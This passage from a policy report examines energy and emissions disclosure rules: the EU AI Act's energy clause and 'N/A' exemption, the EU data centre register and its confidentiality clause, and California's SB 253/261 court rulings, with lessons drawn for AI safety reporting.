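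The Commission replied to Lagodinsky that its role was to decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not to amend it. The Ombudswoman opened her inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to address the energy concerns themselves and to explain why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, as Lagodinsky had proposed. Such an act would give the Code general validity across the EU.

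The inquiry ended without a binding result. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (8 October 2026) announced that the inquiry had closed. The encouragement in the title doesn't remove the exemption or oblige the Commission to remove it.

If the Commission is right about its role, nobody was responsible for correcting a faulty sentence once the drafters had finished. But the Commission could address the problem another way. Article 53(5) empowers it to adopt delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, that set out how to measure and calculate compute and energy so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". If one of these acts included a default calculation from chip-hours, providers could rarely justify answering "N/A".

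### Inference, public access and high-risk systems

Before the Code existed, Alder, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, identified seven gaps and ambiguities in the Act's climate provisions. They read the energy clause as covering only development, and considered the omission of inference, the computing a model does when people use it, the main weakness. Over a model's life, inference can use far more energy than training.

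The Code's drafters later read the clause differently and treated inference as part of a model's energy consumption. But inference energy depends on the hardware and on how people use the model, so the form has an entry only for the number of operations in a benchmark task. An official can't use that number to calculate the energy a model uses in a year without also knowing how much work the model does and on which chips.

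Providers must tell the companies that build on their models what technical means they need. Alder and colleagues had suggested a workaround based on this rule: if the information included hardware requirements, those companies could estimate inference energy themselves. The form does have an entry for required hardware, but a provider that offers its model through an online interface can write "N/A" there too, and many of the most heavily used closed models reach customers that way. Alder and colleagues prefer an explicit inference requirement in the annexes, which would avoid the problem.

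They also want all climate-related disclosures made public, so that customers, researchers and campaigners can put pressure on developers. They argue that trade secrets are no obstacle if companies report only totals for all the servers used. But even a total gives rivals a fair idea of the training compute, so it would be better to publish less precise figures. The form already gives national authorities only an order of magnitude for compute, while the AI Office gets two significant figures. A public range for energy would let customers compare energy use without revealing much that competitors couldn't already estimate.

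For high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in recruitment, the Act requires providers to document the computing resources used in development, training and testing, but not the energy, so anyone who wants an energy figure has to estimate it. The paper's reforms include no separate remedy for this, although extending the energy entry to these systems would be simple enough. The paper proposes abolishing the exemption for open models, arguing that publishing a model's parameters should not excuse a developer from climate reporting. It would also add water use and the emissions from customers' uses of AI, such as oil and gas exploration. Another concern it raises is that a trivial modification might turn a small company into a provider with full duties, but the Commission's one-third rule has largely resolved this.

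Their most useful proposal is to measure energy at the servers and report power usage effectiveness (PUE) separately, which separates the model's efficiency from the data center's. A developer without measurements would have to use the manufacturer's peak power values. This would tend to overestimate energy use, so a developer that wanted to report a lower number would have to measure.

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) objects to the Act's use of energy rather than carbon emissions as the unit of disclosure. Training that uses 1,000 MWh causes about 20 tonnes of emissions on Sweden's grid and about 700 on Poland's, but the Act treats the two alike. The foundation promotes its own carbon standard, but it concedes that energy is easier to measure and verify, and that a carbon rule would force legislators to choose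 among competing databases of grid emissions. Energy is probably the right thing to require, but the form should also include the training location, which it currently omits, so that officials could calculate the emissions themselves.

### The search for a standard method

A common method could come from either a delegated act or a European standard, which the Commission has to request from the EU's standards bodies. The Commission has made such a request, but the bodies have not yet delivered, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. The regulator concludes that the detailed requirements for documenting AI's energy efficiency remain undefined. The Commission's first progress report on these standards is due on 2 August 2028, three years after the duty began.

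In 2024 the Commission also invited bids for a study of how to measure AI's energy use and emissions and how to design a possible label. A public consultation followed in 2026, and MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) gives its dates as 10 April to 15 May. It was aimed at developers and users of general-purpose models and at their suppliers. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the questions covered whether respondents could get the data they needed and which indicators of AI performance would be suitable.

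The question about data is central to the "N/A" dispute because the answers should show whether cloud companies and chip makers withhold what developers need. The AI Office promised a summary based on aggregated data, without direct quotations. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a summary, a measurement framework or a label.

A label would let more people see energy figures than the Act does, but only if the Commission can decide what to divide the energy by. Energy per token is easy to calculate, but it makes a model that needs many more tokens to finish the same job look more efficient than it is. The Green Software Foundation's standard uses tokens for language models and completed workflows for AI agents. A model could rank well per token and badly per workflow, so the consultation's question about performance matters as much as its question about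 electricity.

### Enforcement since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. There is no public record of the AI Office requesting an energy figure from any provider since then, or penalising one over energy. This is weak evidence that it has made no requests, since both the request and the reply could remain confidential. It is stronger evidence that there have been no fines, which would be harder to keep confidential.

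Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported on 12 October that the rules for investigations and fines were still a draft. Under that draft, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A provider that left out its energy figure in 2026 could face a fine in 2031 or, after restarts, as late as 2036. The Code requires signatories to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release, so the evidence should still exist.

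### Starting before the standard is ready

For high-risk systems, the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of at most 16 months for systems in sensitive areas such as employment. The energy duty for general-purpose models began without waiting for standards. The AI Office can easily object to a blank entry, but it has little basis for objecting to a low number if the provider chose a narrow definition of training and described it honestly.

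The early figures may not be comparable, but starting early still had a benefit, because providers had to begin keeping records. If the Commission settles on a method in 2028, anyone with the chip-days and chip types for a 2025 training run can recalculate its energy in a few minutes.

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to include evaluation results, such as those from capability tests, in the same documentation, and the Code's safety and security chapter adds fuller duties for models with systemic risk. Standards for these tests are less settled than those for energy, but waiting for them to settle could leave governments without reports for years while models become more capable. The energy clause is a reasonable precedent for requiring reports before then.

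However, no one can convert an old capability result to a new standard by arithmetic. If testers gave a model two hours to break into a practice network and a later standard allows ten, someone has to rerun the test on the same version of the model. If a duty to report capabilities takes effect before its testing standard is ready, it therefore needs to require developers to preserve that version, along with the tasks, the tools, the time limits and full records of what the model did.

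An exemption for missing information would also do more damage in safety reporting than in energy reporting. An official can use a developer's chip-days to test its claim that it cannot estimate its energy use. A developer that claims there is no reliable test for some dangerous capability may well be right, and a law that accepted "N/A" would then collect the least information about the most poorly understood capabilities. The developer should at least have to report which tests it tried, why it considers them unreliable and what safeguards it has adopted in the meantime.

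## The EU register of data centre energy use

The AI Act collects energy figures from the companies that develop models, while a separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, collects them from the data centres where developers train and run them. Data centre operators first reported in 2024, so this scheme, unlike the AI Act's energy clause, has a public record of how many companies reported and how good their figures were. The figures show little about AI in particular, because an operator reports one set for a whole site, whatever computing its customers do there.

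### What operators report and who may see it

The Directive applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment. At the 1.2 kW per chip assumed earlier, about 400 AI chips would reach that threshold, so any site that trains a leading model is far above it. Centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

Article 12 of the Directive requires member states to make owners and operators publish certain facts about each data centre. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a technical report by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, these include the centre's name, owner and municipality, its floor area and installed power, and its yearly performance on energy, water, waste heat and renewable power. Operators may withhold trade and business secrets.

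In March 2024 the Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which requires operators to send about two dozen indicators for each data centre to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme. They include total energy use, energy used by computing equipment, water use, reused heat, server capacity and data traffic. The first deadline, for 2023 figures, was 15 September 2024, and later deadlines fall on 15 May each year. In the first round, operators could leave out most of the energy and water figures if they gave a reason.

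According to Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by British barristers, European Commission officials can see every reported figure, and national officials can see the figures for centres in their own country. Everyone else can see only the totals and averages for each country and for the EU that the Commission publishes on an online dashboard.

The regulation requires officials to keep each operator's figures secret, even though the Directive calls for the operator to publish them itself.

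### The first round

The technical report counted 770 centres that had reported by June 2025, out of an estimated 2,199 in the EU, or 35 per cent. The share varied enormously between countries:

| Country | Estimated centres | Centres that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
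| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six member states contributed no usable data: Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Estonia sent data for three centres, but as ranges instead of exact numbers.

The 35 per cent is not a compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 includes an unknown number of centres too small to have to report. The estimate draws heavily on Data Center Map, a website where operators list their centres voluntarily. About one in five of the 770 centres that reported was also below 500 kW or didn't state its power. Elsewhere the technical report uses another website's count of 529 centres in Germany, which would lower the share of German centres that reported from 73 to 63 per cent. No member state could supply a complete count of the data centres on its territory, so no authority had a full list of the operators required to report.

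Some of the gaps had innocent causes. Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting the data, and some operators ran into technical faults when they uploaded reports in bulk. Colocation centres, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, often don't have the figures for those servers or have contracts that forbid sharing them. An AI developer that rents its chips knows how its servers were used but can't read the building's meter. A rule that requires only one of them to report will leave gaps unless it also obliges the other to hand over its data.

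### Checking the averages

The first round's averages contain an obvious error, which anyone can find with one multiplication. The 770 centres reported an average installed power of 17,075 kW. Equipment of that size running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year would use:

17,075 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 150 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

Yet the average reported energy use, including cooling, was 19.8 GWh. If both averages were right, Europe's data centres would be running at about 13 per cent of their capacity.

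The medians, which a few extreme values can't distort, are believable. The median installed power was 1,287 kW, enough to use 11.3 GWh in a year at full power, and the median reported use was 8.0 GWh, or 71 per cent of that. The two medians may come from different centres, but the ratio is reasonable for equipment that rarely runs at full power and needs cooling. German averages in the same report are also consistent, with 2,931 kW of installed power and 14.1 GWh of use, 55 per cent of what that equipment would use at full power.

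The most likely explanation is that a few operators entered their power in the wrong unit. If the operator of a 5,000 kW centre entered the figure in watts, the database would record 5 million kW, several times the output of a large nuclear reactor. About 720 centres gave a power figure, so one such error would raise the EU average by roughly 6,900 kW, and two would account for four fifths of the reported average. The technical report attributes some of the odd averages to outliers and possible confusion over units.

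EY and its partners ran more systematic checks. One compared each centre's installed power in kilowatts with its annual energy use in kilowatt-hours. A centre failed only if it reported less energy for the year than its equipment would use in one hour at full power, and about 20 did. EY and its partners also calculated how many hours each centre would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. This check flagged 183 centres, many with results below 50 hours or above the 8,760 hours in a year. Overall, about 77 per cent of the centres passed the checks for realistic ranges.

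Confidentiality made errors harder to resolve. EY's team signed a declaration of confidentiality and received selected indicators without the data centres' names or exact locations. It could spot implausible figures, but it couldn't look up a centre's planning documents or the owner's sustainability report to find the right ones. The team proposes a warning that appears as soon as an operator enters an implausible value. This would catch a slip between watts and kilowatts before it reached the database, but it wouldn't stop an operator from entering a false but plausible value.

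### Later rounds

Public information about later rounds is mostly totals. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the Commission's figures for 2025 as 20.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, about as much as Croatia uses, and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. It also reports yearly increases of 26 per cent for electricity and 52 per cent for water, based on incomplete data. Some of that growth may come from centres that reported for the first time, but the totals can't show how much.

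The 20.7 TWh total for Europe is almost certainly far too low. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation on the first phase of the establishment* (2023), an early draft of the 2024 regulation, estimated that the EU's data centres used 76.8 TWh in 2018, before the boom in AI. That estimate also covers centres below 500 kW and may include the United Kingdom, then still a member, but these differences are unlikely to explain an almost fourfold gap. *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that most centres were still not disclosing their water and electricity use.

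The Directive leaves penalties to the member states. No fine against an operator for failing to report appears to be public, although a national authority could have imposed one without announcing it.

### The German law

Germany passed its own Energy Efficiency Act in November 2023, before the EU database existed. The Act requires data centres of 300 kW or more to report, including smaller sites that the EU rule leaves out. This partly explains the high German count. If we count only centres that reported at least 500 kW, Germany still has 262 reports for its estimated 456 centres, or 57 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the EU as a whole.

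The Act also limits PUE and requires new centres to reuse waste heat. Centres that open from July 2026 must reuse at least 10 per cent of their energy as waste heat, rising to 15 per cent for those that open from July 2027 and 20 per cent from July 2028. Each centre has up to two years after it starts operating to comply. These targets are demanding, since data from the first round imply that EU data centres reuse about 1.9 per cent of their heat. German officials need the reported figures to decide whether a centre is breaking the law, whereas the EU rules do not yet require any particular level of performance.

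As passed, the Act allowed fines of up to €100,000. Reading meters and filling in a form costs less than that, so an operator indifferent to disclosure would do better to report. But the fine is trivial for a large cloud company that wants to keep a figure secret. The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is 3,000 times as high.

It is hard to tell how much of the German response came from the fines, because Germany also had an early national law that gave operators a clear domestic duty. Even so, Germany missed the deadline for passing its data to the Commission. The comparison with Sweden suggests that national enforcement and administration matter a great deal, because under the same EU regulation the reporting rate was 73 per cent in Germany and 7 per cent in Sweden.

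### How the figures became confidential

The Commission's draft of December 2023 already limited the published data to totals and averages, but it did not require officials to keep the figures for individual centres secret. Anyone could still have requested those figures under the laws on access to documents and environmental information, and an official would have had to consider the request.

Microsoft and DigitalEurope proposed the wording that blocked that route, in a consultation that ended in January 2024. The final regulation appeared in March with their text almost unchanged as Article 5(5). The article requires the Commission and member states to keep all information on individual centres confidential. It also declares in advance that such information affects operators' commercial interests, which is a legal ground for refusing a request. Landmark Chambers adds that the Commission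 consulted many others and did not adopt other changes the two organisations suggested.

In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities, reminding them that they had to keep the figures confidential. Schmidt and Joyner revealed the email and the origin of the clause in April 2026. The Commission told them that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is true of what the database would publish, but the December draft contained nothing like the ban on answering requests. The day after their story appeared, The News published an AFP report, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026), in which the Commission denied copying the lobbyists' text word for word.

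A group of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) then called on the Commission to reconsider the clause and publish more detailed environmental data, according to Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers challenge confidentiality rules on data centre emissions data*.

### Competitors, attackers and the Aarhus Convention

Microsoft's submission, which Landmark Chambers quotes, gave competition and security as reasons for secrecy. Rivals could use high energy use and data traffic at a site to identify where demand is strong and where to invest. An attacker who knew a centre's total bandwidth could work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, and could use detailed traffic records to tell whether an attempted attack was working. Some sites also hold government data at locations that their operators want to keep confidential.

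The security argument is reasonable for bandwidth, but it barely applies to a yearly figure for water. Microsoft was concerned about traffic records more detailed than monthly, but the regulation collects yearly figures. The Commission could have withheld the traffic indicators and sensitive sites and published the rest. Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission relied only on commercial interests to justify Article 5(5), although the law has a separate exception for public security.

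The competition argument is stronger, because electricity use indicates how much computing a company does. But a centre with many customers reports one annual figure for all their work, which reveals much less than the energy use of a single training run would. The figure for a centre that one AI developer uses for training would reveal more, but delaying publication by a year or two would protect most of the information a rival could use.

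Lawyers have focused on the clause's blanket form. The Aarhus Convention, which the EU joined in 2005, gives the public a right to environmental information. Authorities may refuse a request in order to protect a legitimate economic interest, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh the interest against the public interest in disclosure. In a 2010 case from the Netherlands, the EU's Court of Justice held that officials must weigh these interests in each case, although lawmakers may give them general criteria. The committee that oversees the Convention later found Slovakia in breach because its nuclear authority had declared whole categories of information confidential with no possibility of release.

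Article 5(5) looks much like the Slovak rule. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, served on the Convention's committee for 19 years and could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection as a commercial secret.

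The legal objection to Article 5(5) is that it doesn't let officials weigh the interests for and against disclosure. An official who did weigh them might still refuse to release some figures. The Convention most strongly protects access to information about emissions, and it is debatable whether electricity use counts, since the emissions usually come from a power station elsewhere.

### A letter grade instead of a total

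On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The scheme will give the public its first official information about individual data centres, on a label like the ones on fridges and washing machines.

Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's guide to the July draft, explains how the labelling works. Each year, starting by 15 August 2027, the database generates a label for every centre above 500 kW. The label grades the centre from A to G on PUE and on water used per kilowatt-hour of computing. A PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A, and one above 1.90 earns a G. The label also covers the centre's electricity sources, flexibility towards the grid and readiness to reuse heat.

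Having two grades makes it harder for a data centre to look efficient by using more of one resource to save another. Switching to evaporative cooling can lower a centre's PUE by saving electricity, but it uses more water, which would worsen the centre's water grade.

Both grades are ratios, however, and a ratio doesn't show how much a centre uses. A centre that uses 100 GWh a year at a PUE of 1.15 gets an A, and one that uses 5 GWh at a PUE of 2.0 gets a G, although the first puts 20 times as much load on the grid. This pattern will be common, since centres above 10 MW had an average PUE of 1.21 in the first round, while those between 500 and 1,000 kW averaged 1.64.

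Whether that matters depends on the reader. A company choosing where to rent servers can use the letter to see which centre wastes least. Linklaters expects the label to influence public procurement and green finance, where buyers and lenders also compare centres. Someone who lives next door and worries about the water supply needs the total. In the terms of *Full Disclosure*, the label suits customers' decisions but not those of neighbours and local councils.

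The industry also dislikes the scheme. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, responded with *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). The point about geography has some merit, because a centre in southern Spain needs more cooling than an equally well-run one in Finland.

A bigger weakness is that nobody has to audit the figures behind the letters, so a centre's grade depends on the operator's own numbers. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028, and Linklaters says it may consider auditing or certifying part of the data. In the first round, the technical report found the PUE missing or doubtful for 94 centres, about one in seven. A wrong PUE matters more on a public label, where it could win the operator a contract, than in a confidential database, where it mostly distorts an average.

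Parliament and the member states had two months to object to the regulation before it could take effect. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign page, urged MEPs to object by 9 November, mainly because of the confidentiality clause. Parliament can only accept or reject a delegated regulation as a whole, so an objection would also have blocked the public label and left the 2024 version of Article 5(5) in force. As of early December 2026 there was no report that Parliament had objected.

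### The requests in 27 countries and the complaint

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, filed freedom of information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators and asked the Commission for a sample of its data. Its reporters say they met a "wall of silence" (*Data Centre Silence*, 2026).

The newsroom then took the matter to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission is breaching the public's rights to information, to participation in decisions and to justice. The newsroom wants the actual figures for electricity, water and waste heat, and objects that the new label replaces them with efficiency ratios. The database already holds the totals, so the Commission can't claim that providing them would be technically difficult.

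The committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible, but no outcome was public by early December. If it admitted the complaint, it would only be agreeing to examine the case. Even a finding against the EU would not delete Article 5(5), although it would put pressure on the Commission to amend it.

People near proposed sites have an immediate use for the figures. *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that in early November more than 100 groups planned protests across 15 European countries to demand a halt to new data centre projects. Without official figures, these groups rely on outside estimates. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), published on 3 December, estimated the energy use, water use and emissions of thousands of planned projects and concluded that the projects could raise data centres' electricity use tenfold.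 Operators who think such estimates are too high can't refute them convincingly without disclosing their own figures.

### What to publish when the reports stay secret

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that its internal reason for secrecy was that operators might stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if every centre's figures became public. The first round of reporting gives this argument little support. Operators had a promise of complete confidentiality, and roughly two thirds of the estimated centres still sent nothing. Publicity might have lowered the response further, but confidentiality wasn't enough to get most centres to report. Penalties are the usual remedy when a regulator expects companies to break a reporting law whenever the result is unwelcome.

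Confidential reports can still be useful if officials act on them. The Commission used the scheme to prepare its label, and it plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, after consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December, according to Nordqvist's *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (2026). The law may not require much, since Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported in late November on a leaked draft with no new binding commitments. Outsiders can't judge whether the evidence supports that approach, because the Commission holds the data and the public sees only averages that include some wildly wrong numbers.

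Safety reports will need more secrecy than energy figures do, which makes it more important to separate the contents of a report from the record of how the regulator handled it. A safety regulator could publish, without revealing any test in detail:

- which developers owed a report, and which of them filed one on time
- which parts it checked, and how many reports failed
- what it required the developer to do as a result.

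Authorities could arguably name data centre operators that sent no data, because Article 5(5) protects only information that operators have communicated to the database. But no member state has a complete list of its data centres, so authorities would struggle to identify all of these operators. A safety regulator could quickly list the companies that train the most capable AI models, because there are few of them.

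Legislators should also set the limits of confidentiality in the law itself. The Directive told operators to publish their figures, with an exception for trade secrets. A few months later, in secondary legislation that attracted little public attention, the Commission declared all figures for individual centres commercially sensitive. A safety law that leaves confidentiality to later rules risks the same outcome. It would be safer for the law to name the kinds of information a developer may withhold, such as the methods testers used to get dangerous help from a model, and to make the developer justify each redaction to someone who can overrule it.

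## California's emissions law and the limits of compelled speech

California requires large companies to disclose their emissions publicly, whereas the EU keeps the figures for each data centre secret. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech, and business groups argue that a mandatory emissions report is compelled speech. On 9 November 2026 a federal appeals court partly agreed. The court allowed a requirement to report emissions a company has already caused but found a requirement to assess future risks probably unconstitutional, a distinction that matters for safety reporting.

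### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill (SB) 253 and a companion law, SB 261, in October 2023. SB 253 applies to public and private US companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, including revenue from outside the state. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies.

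SB 253 divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as a gas turbine on its site. Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers suppliers, customers and other sources outside its control. The first reports, on Scopes 1 and 2 only, were due on 10 November 2026. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), had already moved the deadline from June to August, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025). Scope 3 reports were to start in 2027.

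SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them and what they are doing about those risks.

SB 253 also requires companies to hire an independent assurance provider to check their figures, a requirement the EU's register of data centres lacks. From 2026 the provider gives "limited assurance" on Scope 1 and 2 figures, meaning that a fairly light review found no sign of a serious error. From 2030 it must give "reasonable assurance", a positive opinion based on more extensive testing.

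CARB can fine a company up to $500,000 a year for filing late, not filing or otherwise breaking SB 253, and up to $50,000 a year under SB 261. For the smallest company SB 253 covers, $500,000 is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue, one-sixtieth of the AI Act's 3 per cent ceiling. A large developer that wanted to keep its emissions private could easily afford the Californian fine, although the fine would attract attention.

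CARB was lenient in the first year. Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Pauses California's SB 261* summarises CARB's November 2025 guidance as "provide what you have". Under that guidance, companies that had not been collecting data could submit a letter instead. CARB also said it would not insist on assurance in 2026, so the first figures may be no better checked than those in the EU register.

### What OpenAI filed and what a company total leaves out

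OpenAI filed Scope 1 and 2 reports in California, but a company spokesman declined to share them with WIRED, according to Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026). As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI's figures nor any information on whether Anthropic had filed appeared to be public. SB 253 calls for public disclosure, so both companies' figures should eventually become public.

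Even then, a company's total emissions will reveal little about its AI. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) quotes the energy researcher Eric Masanet as saying that technology companies' reports have "no line item for AI". The emissions from a single model are even harder to identify. Suppose a company reports 5 million tonnes, and one of its training runs used 100 GWh on a grid that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. The run would account for 35,000 tonnes, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Microsoft's emissions rose 25 per cent in 2025 and Meta's 45 per cent, so changes elsewhere in a company could easily hide a run of that size.

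The division into scopes creates a bigger gap for developers that rent their computers. SB 253 tells companies to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used accounting standard, which generally places emissions from electricity used in a data centre in the operator's Scope 2 and the customer's Scope 3. Depending on the contract, a tenant that controls a leased building may have to count its electricity as its own. But a developer that rents everything from a cloud company could truthfully report little more than the emissions of its offices. The cloud company's total would include the emissions from the training run, combined with those from all its other customers' work.

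This matters for OpenAI, which has historically leased capacity in data centres that other companies, including Microsoft and Vantage, operate.

As in Europe, campaigners have turned to estimates. On 2 December the legal group ClientEarth and the Dutch advocacy group Leitmotiv filed a complaint with human rights experts at the United Nations, partly over OpenAI's lack of public documentation. *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026) puts OpenAI's emissions for 2026 to 2030 at 115.78 million metric tons, or about 23 million a year. Bot Mutiny gives more than 127 million tons, which is almost certainly the same estimate in US short tons, since 115.78 million metric tons equals 127.6 million short tons. The complainants say the five-year total is more than Norway and Ireland together emit in one year.

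The estimate includes the construction of data centres and the manufacture of chips, which would normally count as Scope 3. It leaves out the private gas plants that a growing number of data centres are building. OpenAI's Californian filings could not show whether the estimate is right, because they cover only Scopes 1 and 2.

### How the court divided the two laws

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024. They argued in a motion, quoted in Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*, that the laws would make companies "speak the State's preferred views on climate change". A trial judge refused to block either law in August 2025, and the groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its *Order re Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025) paused SB 261 that November but let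 SB 253 go ahead. The full ruling came a year later, the day before the first reports were due.

American courts apply three main standards when a government makes a business speak:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than it has to, a test that few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, the usual test for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest that the law directly advances without going much further than necessary.
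- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's goods or services, and requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim and no undue burden.

The standard often decides the case, so most of the argument concerned what kind of speech each report is.

The court held that Scope 1 and 2 emissions figures are commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the majority's reasons: the figures are facts about a company's own operations, they bear on investors' decisions, and they "function like product warnings in capital markets". Companies do not have to accept blame or endorse California's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and left open whether the more lenient *Zauderer*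 standard would also apply.

The court accepted two of California's aims, giving investors accurate information and reducing emissions. It rejected a third, preventing misleading speech, because the state had not shown that companies routinely mislead people when they talk about the climate. The court also rejected the Chamber's argument that California could have covered only listed companies or estimated the emissions itself. It relied on studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 per cent when governments made Scope 1 and 2 reporting mandatory, in line with the British result that Saeri and colleagues cite.

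According to the law firm King & Spalding, the Chamber argued at the January hearing that Scope 3 reporting forces a company to assume responsibility for other companies' emissions. The court held that Scope 3 figures are not commercial speech, because they concern the conduct of third parties and are too loosely connected to the company's own operations. It therefore applied strict scrutiny.

A company would have to collect Scope 3 data from suppliers or use industry averages. The court found that neither source was accurate enough to justify compelling disclosure when California could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. It also thought the figures were too remote from investors' decisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the state had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces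 emissions.

SB 261, which covers climate-risk reports, also failed strict scrutiny. Companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should influence their business models and strategies. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments" and thought California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

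Lawyers had offered the court a reasonable answer to this objection. Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* reports counsel's example of a company that discloses supply risks from the war in Ukraine without taking a position on the war. Listed companies already describe future risks to investors every year, so it is hard to believe that a prediction alone makes a report unconstitutional, and the ruling doesn't require that reading. The court objected to predictions combined with value judgements on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state had chosen.

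The ruling is preliminary. The court decided only whether the challengers were likely to succeed, and the trial court has not reached a final judgment. One of the three judges dissented in part. WilmerHale put the deadline for requesting a rehearing at around 23 November, and an appeal to the Supreme Court is possible.

The trial court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, California could lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports too, although the appeals court found nothing wrong with them.

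### Earlier cases about technology companies

Two rulings from 2024 are more closely related to AI than the emissions case is, because both concern what California may require technology companies to report about their own services.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, describe how they moderated each one, and count the posts they had flagged. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the law. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny, because the law made companies express views on controversial subjects in categories set by the state. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the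 contested parts. Companies must still publish their terms of service, a requirement X had not managed to block.

The court blocked the requirement to report counts of flagged posts along with the requirement to report definitions, because someone has to decide what qualifies as hate speech before counting it. A disclosure requirement can therefore fail as compelled speech even if it asks only for a number.

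*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required online services, before launching a feature that children were likely to use, to assess whether it might expose them to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies judge which speech was harmful. California argued that the reports were confidential, but the court said compelled speech can raise constitutional problems even when only the government reads it. The court suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk from a service might be acceptable.

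xAI's challenge concerns an AI disclosure law. Since January 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used in training. xAI argued that the requirement compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal, arguing that transparency is "an important governmental interest". That phrase suggests California expects intermediate scrutiny.

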